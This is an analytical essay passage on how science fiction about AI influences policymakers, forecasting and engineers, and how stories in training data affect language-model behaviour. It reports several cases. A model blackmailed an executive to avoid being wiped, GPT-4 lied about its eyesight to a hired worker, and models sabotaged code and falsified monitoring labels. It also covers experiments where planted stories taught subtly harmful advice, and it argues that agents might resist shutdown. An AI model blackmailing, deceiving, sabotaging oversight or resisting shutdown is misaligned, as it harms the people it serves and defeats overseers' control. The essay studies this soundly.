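Officials can also draw lessons from a film that its makers did not intend. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found that some American defence officials used science fiction to orient themselves in debates about military AI. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, used the *Terminator* films to think about competition with China and Russia. Such references invite people to picture rival countries owning Terminators while their own country has none. Campaigners against autonomous weapons use the same image to argue that nobody should build them. Since people use the films to support both conclusions, the films can't be the reason for either, but they may make both sides more certain that such weapons are coming.

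Stories may also influence governments more slowly, by making some choices look sensible and others unthinkable. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) applies this idea to AI, using the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared pictures of a future shaped by technology. A government that pictures a race to superintelligence will look for ways to win it or call a truce, while one that pictures AI as the latest tool of powerful companies will think of competition law and workers' rights. This kind of influence is plausible and would matter more than the effect of any film on a president, but it is much harder to test because officials may choose the picture that suits a policy they already want.

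In June 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, invoked *The Terminator* to oppose a clause in a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. She had voted for the bill when the House narrowly passed it, then admitted that she had not known the clause was there. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back unchanged, and said she would not vote for the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines. Her main argument, however, was that Washington should not take power from the states, an objection that did not depend on the film. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, after governors and state attorneys general of both parties had defended their right to regulate and campaigners had raised the safety of children online.

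## Can fiction tell us what advanced AI will do?

Fiction is poor evidence of how likely any future is, because authors choose plots for their drama. It is better at showing what might follow from an idea and whether we would like the result. Fiction may now also affect AI directly, since language models learn from text that includes stories about AI.

### Why a plot is not a sample

Yudkowsky found that when he brought up advanced AI, people answered more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argued that this is a mistake in reasoning even when nobody believes the films. We learn how a kind of event usually turns out from real examples, but a film's events never happened, and a writer chose them to hold an audience. He borrowed an illustration from Bostrom, who asked when anyone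 last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes defeating a robot army, but it would be dull to watch.

Readers who correct for drama also have to allow for how specific a story is, because it must commit to one version of events. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 percent chance, another 20 percent, and admit to knowing nothing about the rest. To show why novelists don't write this way, Yudkowsky wrote an unreadable scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent.

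Added details make a story more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though its scenario was only one way relations could end.

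Each uncertain detail in a film plot makes the whole plot less likely to come true. Suppose that a computer gains a mind, comes to fear its makers, attacks them, fails to kill them all and loses the war that follows. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole plot has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. It is therefore about twice as likely to be wrong as right, even though each step is likely. Five more details at 80 percent each would reduce the plot's chance to about 11 percent.

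Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion of AI from a film's plot. He described the plot of *The Matrix* as a "100-bit proposition", meaning that it would take 100 bits of evidence to single it out from about 10³⁰ equally likely possibilities. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so after 98 bits only four are left, and the plot has a one-in-four chance. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but it shows that nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few futures worth discussing, a step that someone skips by first asking whether AI will put us in pods.

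Yudkowsky doubted that many viewers think films predict the future. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. Instead, people seem to treat the attack as something that happened on a planet much like ours, and ask whether it will happen here. Yudkowsky once treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone had cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that connecting brains to computers would not raise intelligence much. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character as if he were real.

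### Refuting the film is not enough

An improbable story can still have a probable ending, because there may be other ways to reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that people could lose control of AI in four independent ways, each with a one-in-three chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 percent, even though each story is probably false. Finding flaws in one plot therefore does little to show that its ending is unlikely.

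Eden complained that critics of the singularity often attack the plot of a film and believe they have answered the researchers, and that some have even attributed film plots to writers who had taken care to reject them. Showing that Skynet's hatred makes no sense is a good objection to *The Terminator*, but it doesn't address the researchers' case, which is about AI that is indifferent to humans.

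The rule against fictional evidence applies to people who fear AI because of Skynet and also to those who dismiss a warning because it sounds like Skynet. Writers have imagined so many disasters that any real one would probably resemble a film. Eden himself chose the story of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a half-trained pupil starts something powerful and cannot stop it. He also granted that some science fiction had greatly improved our understanding of AI's risks.

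### Are the frightening stories really about us?

The most thorough recent case for yes is Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter. She begins with a supposedly true story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could not solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a person to do it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Gefter calls this account "wildly misleading", because the people running the test had guided the model. (The lie about eyesight does seem to have been the model's own.)

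Testers can also influence the results in less obvious ways. In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) argues that researchers who think of AI systems in terms of intentions, personas and feelings build those categories into their tests. A test of whether a model will scheme to save itself needs a threat and an opportunity to scheme, which are also common plot elements in thrillers.

Gefter's strongest argument is that wanting to survive depends on having to keep oneself alive. She draws on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo's account of living cells. A cell must keep taking in material and rebuilding itself or it falls apart, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A chatbot has no such stakes, because its words have no effect on whether it goes on existing. A machine that really had to maintain itself would put its own needs first and be much less useful. It might, for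 example, put off a job because it was overheating. On this view, people project their own fear of death onto chatbots, and AI companies repeat the idea that AI wants to survive because it makes their products look powerful.

This is persuasive about what current systems care about, but less so about what they might do. A chess program protects its king without caring about it, because it cannot win without one. An AI agent might likewise resist being switched off because it could not finish its task. Gefter rejects this argument, saying that self-preservation must be a system's central goal and cannot serve another one. That may be true of caring, but not of behaviour, since the chess program protects its king in order to win.

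Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Gefter interviewed, shares much of Gefter's scepticism but warned that systems with access to a person's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing". In 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. These actions, like the break-in at Hugging Face, are problems whether or not the models wanted anything.

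### Stories as thought experiments

Fiction can provide counterexamples to general claims about AI, and these only have to be possible, whereas a useful forecast has to be probable. For example, someone might claim that any machine will be safe as long as it protects people from harm. The humanoids in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" obey that rule and ruin everyone's life, which reveals a flaw in the rule even though nobody will build them. Fiction can also help people work out what they value. Readers of Banks can ask whether they would want to live in the Culture, and their answer is informative even if the Culture is impossible.

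The weakness of the method is that the author decides what happens, whereas a laboratory experiment can surprise the person running it. An author can make a bad idea work or a good one fail, so readers have to check each step for themselves, as with the human batteries in *The Matrix*.

Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) criticizes Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because that is its only goal. The essay argues that such thought experiments tell us less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. That is a good reason not to use them as forecasts. But Bostrom's example also makes the logical point that a machine could destroy us without disliking us, which is true regardless of our fears.

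#### Hits and misses

A fair test of whether science fiction predicts the future applies the same standard to every story, whereas people who defend it as prophecy tend to list its successes. A prediction should count as a success only if it was specific enough to be wrong, was not already true when the story appeared, and later came true.

| Story | Claim | What has happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
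| Murray Leinster, "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) | Homes have linked machines that answer questions, and a faulty one starts explaining how to commit crimes | Chatbots answer almost anything, and users find ways around the safeguards | Hit |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | By 2001 a computer converses fluently, plays chess well and runs a crewed ship to Jupiter | Chess arrived in time, fluent conversation came about twenty years late, and nobody has flown to Jupiter | One hit, two misses |
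| *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) | An android finds science easy and jokes very hard | Chatbots wrote passable jokes years before they did original science | Miss |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | A defence network becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war in August 1997 | No such war | Miss |
| *Manna* (2003) | Software directs workers step by step before robots can replace them | Apps assign, time and rate the work of drivers and couriers | Mostly a hit, though some warehouses already gave spoken instructions |
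| *Her* (2013) | People fall in love with a program that talks to them | Some users of companion chatbots say they are in love | Hit |

In this small selection, the correct predictions are mostly about how people would use machines, and the wrong ones are about dates and what would be difficult for machines. This may be because writers know more about people than about machines, or it may be an accident of which stories came to mind. If 1,000 stories each make ten guesses, and each guess has a 5 percent chance of coming true, about 500 will come true by luck. People are more likely to remember those than the other 9,500.

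Most of these stories also portray AI as a character, an inaccuracy the table doesn't show. Bender (2026) lists some of the unrelated technologies called AI, including programs that calculate the shapes of proteins, translate text or match photographs of the same person. Few of these technologies resemble the characters in the stories.

#### A test made from 824 works

Fiction can also supply test questions. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) prompted a language model to recall moments in 824 works when a robot or an AI made an important decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions with a range of possible answers. In one, WALL-E finds a green sprout and must decide whether to save it or keep compacting rubbish. People then judged the answers to 51 of the questions.

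The machines in the original works made the choice that people wanted only 21.2 percent of the time. A current language model made that choice 79.4 percent of the time, or 95.8 percent when the researchers gave it rules generated from other science-fiction scenarios. The rules also worked well on a separate test based on real images and hospital injury reports.

The gap between 21.2 and 79.4 percent is better evidence about fiction than about AI. If all 51 questions count equally, chance could move the lower figure by about 11 points either way, but even 32 percent would be very poor. We would expect a score that low if writers put their machines in situations where something goes wrong. The high score for real models is weaker evidence that they are safe, because choosing a good answer from a list is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

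The language model also relied on what it had learned in training rather than on the books and scripts themselves, and it made mistakes. In its output, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the film Skynet is protecting itself. Also, 95 of the 824 works were scientific books, including Bostrom's, which discusses the paperclip machine.

### Engineers who copy what they read and watched

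Some of fiction's predictions come true because engineers liked them. Joseph Engelberger, whose company put the first industrial robot to work at General Motors in 1961, credited Asimov's stories with his interest in robots. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot with a warm, expressive voice, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "her", the title of a film in which Scarlett Johansson voices an AI. Johansson said Altman had asked her to voice the product and she had refused. OpenAI withdrew one of the chatbot's voices after people noticed that it resembled hers, although the company said it belonged to another actress.

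Examples like these are easy to collect, but researchers have rarely studied the influence systematically. *What AI researchers read* reports pilot interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain. Literature played a part in their choice of career, their research focus, their thinking about ethics and the futures they imagined. *Culture in the Code* (2026) suggests that English-language science fiction of the mid-twentieth century probably did most to shape Silicon Valley's stories about its own origins. It compares these stories with myths in the Trobriand Islands that justify present claims to land by telling of ancestors who emerged from the ground there.

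It is hard to know what engineers would have built without fiction. General Motors had good reason to want a machine that could handle hot metal castings, regardless of what Engelberger had read. Fiction probably influences a product's form more than whether it exists. Engineers can also copy the attractive part of a story and leave out the warning. OpenAI gave its customers something like Samantha's voice, but the film ends with Samantha leaving everyone who loves her.

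### Language models that learn from stories about AI

When Yudkowsky wrote his essay, a film had no obvious way to affect how a real AI would behave. Language models have changed that. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. In a situation this second stage hasn't prepared it for, the model may continue the scene as the text from the first stage suggests, and that text includes many stories about AIs that refuse to be switched off.

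Language models can absorb fiction as fact. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and wrote up in two obviously bogus papers. Language models later presented it as real to people who asked for medical information. Several teams have now tested whether invented stories also change how a model behaves.

#### Stories of well-behaved AIs

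Anthropic's best-known test of this kind puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 percent of runs.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer account of the same research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They think the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned about AI characters, "most likely" from science fiction. As evidence, they cite a related test in which the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

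They then had a language model write new stories in which an AI follows Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories account for only part of that drop. Compared with training on the documents alone, adding about 12,000 stories cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

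Another method, which used no stories, was to train a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the model's misbehaviour on these tests to about zero. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, although Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on very similar scenarios.

The result reached the public through headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). That claim is stronger than the evidence. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but did not remove the bad ones, so the improvement doesn't show that the bad stories caused the problem. The researchers are also unsure which feature of the added stories helped. Many showed an AI handling criticism calmly or setting healthy boundaries, but perhaps any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

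#### Taking the AI text out

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried removing text about AI from training data. They trained small language models from scratch on collections of text that differed only in their content about AI. They then gave each model questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. In one question, taken from "AI 2027", the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to itself. The questions came in two sets, and the documents added to some collections covered the situations in only the first set.

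| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The usual mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The usual mixture does seem to make a model behave worse, at least in tests, and adding good examples helps far more than removing bad ones. But the filter removed news reports and research papers as well as villains such as HAL, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference was due to fiction. Safety researchers' own warnings could have caused some of it. The harm from the extra bad examples also disappeared after the usual assistant training. The model trained on them then chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on the usual mixture.

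Tice and colleagues found that fiction worked much less well than their other documents. They rewrote old novels to include a good AI, for instance by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. This probably worked less well because most of a novel is plot and scenery, and the events in these novels have little in common with the test questions. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained why the AI made its choices, or because Anthropic's models were more capable.

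#### Characters who resemble the assistant

A model can also pick up habits from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model gave such advice in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user and never with a polite one. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was about 1 percent.

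In further experiments, models were more likely to copy characters who resembled them. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, a model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 percent. If this also applies to ordinary fiction, HAL may be a worse influence than Skynet, because he is polite and useful until his mission is in danger. This is a guess, because the study's stories were 500 to 1,000 words long, had no real plot and were unlike published fiction.

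None of these experiments measures the effect of existing novels and films. Language models wrote nearly all of the added texts for the experiments, and the one filter that removed published work also removed almost everything else about AI. The effect of films is even harder to assess, because a language model trained only on text is exposed to *The Terminator* only through scripts, plot summaries, reviews and jokes. A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes fiction about AI and writing about that fiction, give both the same assistant training, and then compare them. This would be expensive because it would have to include large models, where the effect might differ, but Tice and colleagues have already shown how to do it on a small scale.
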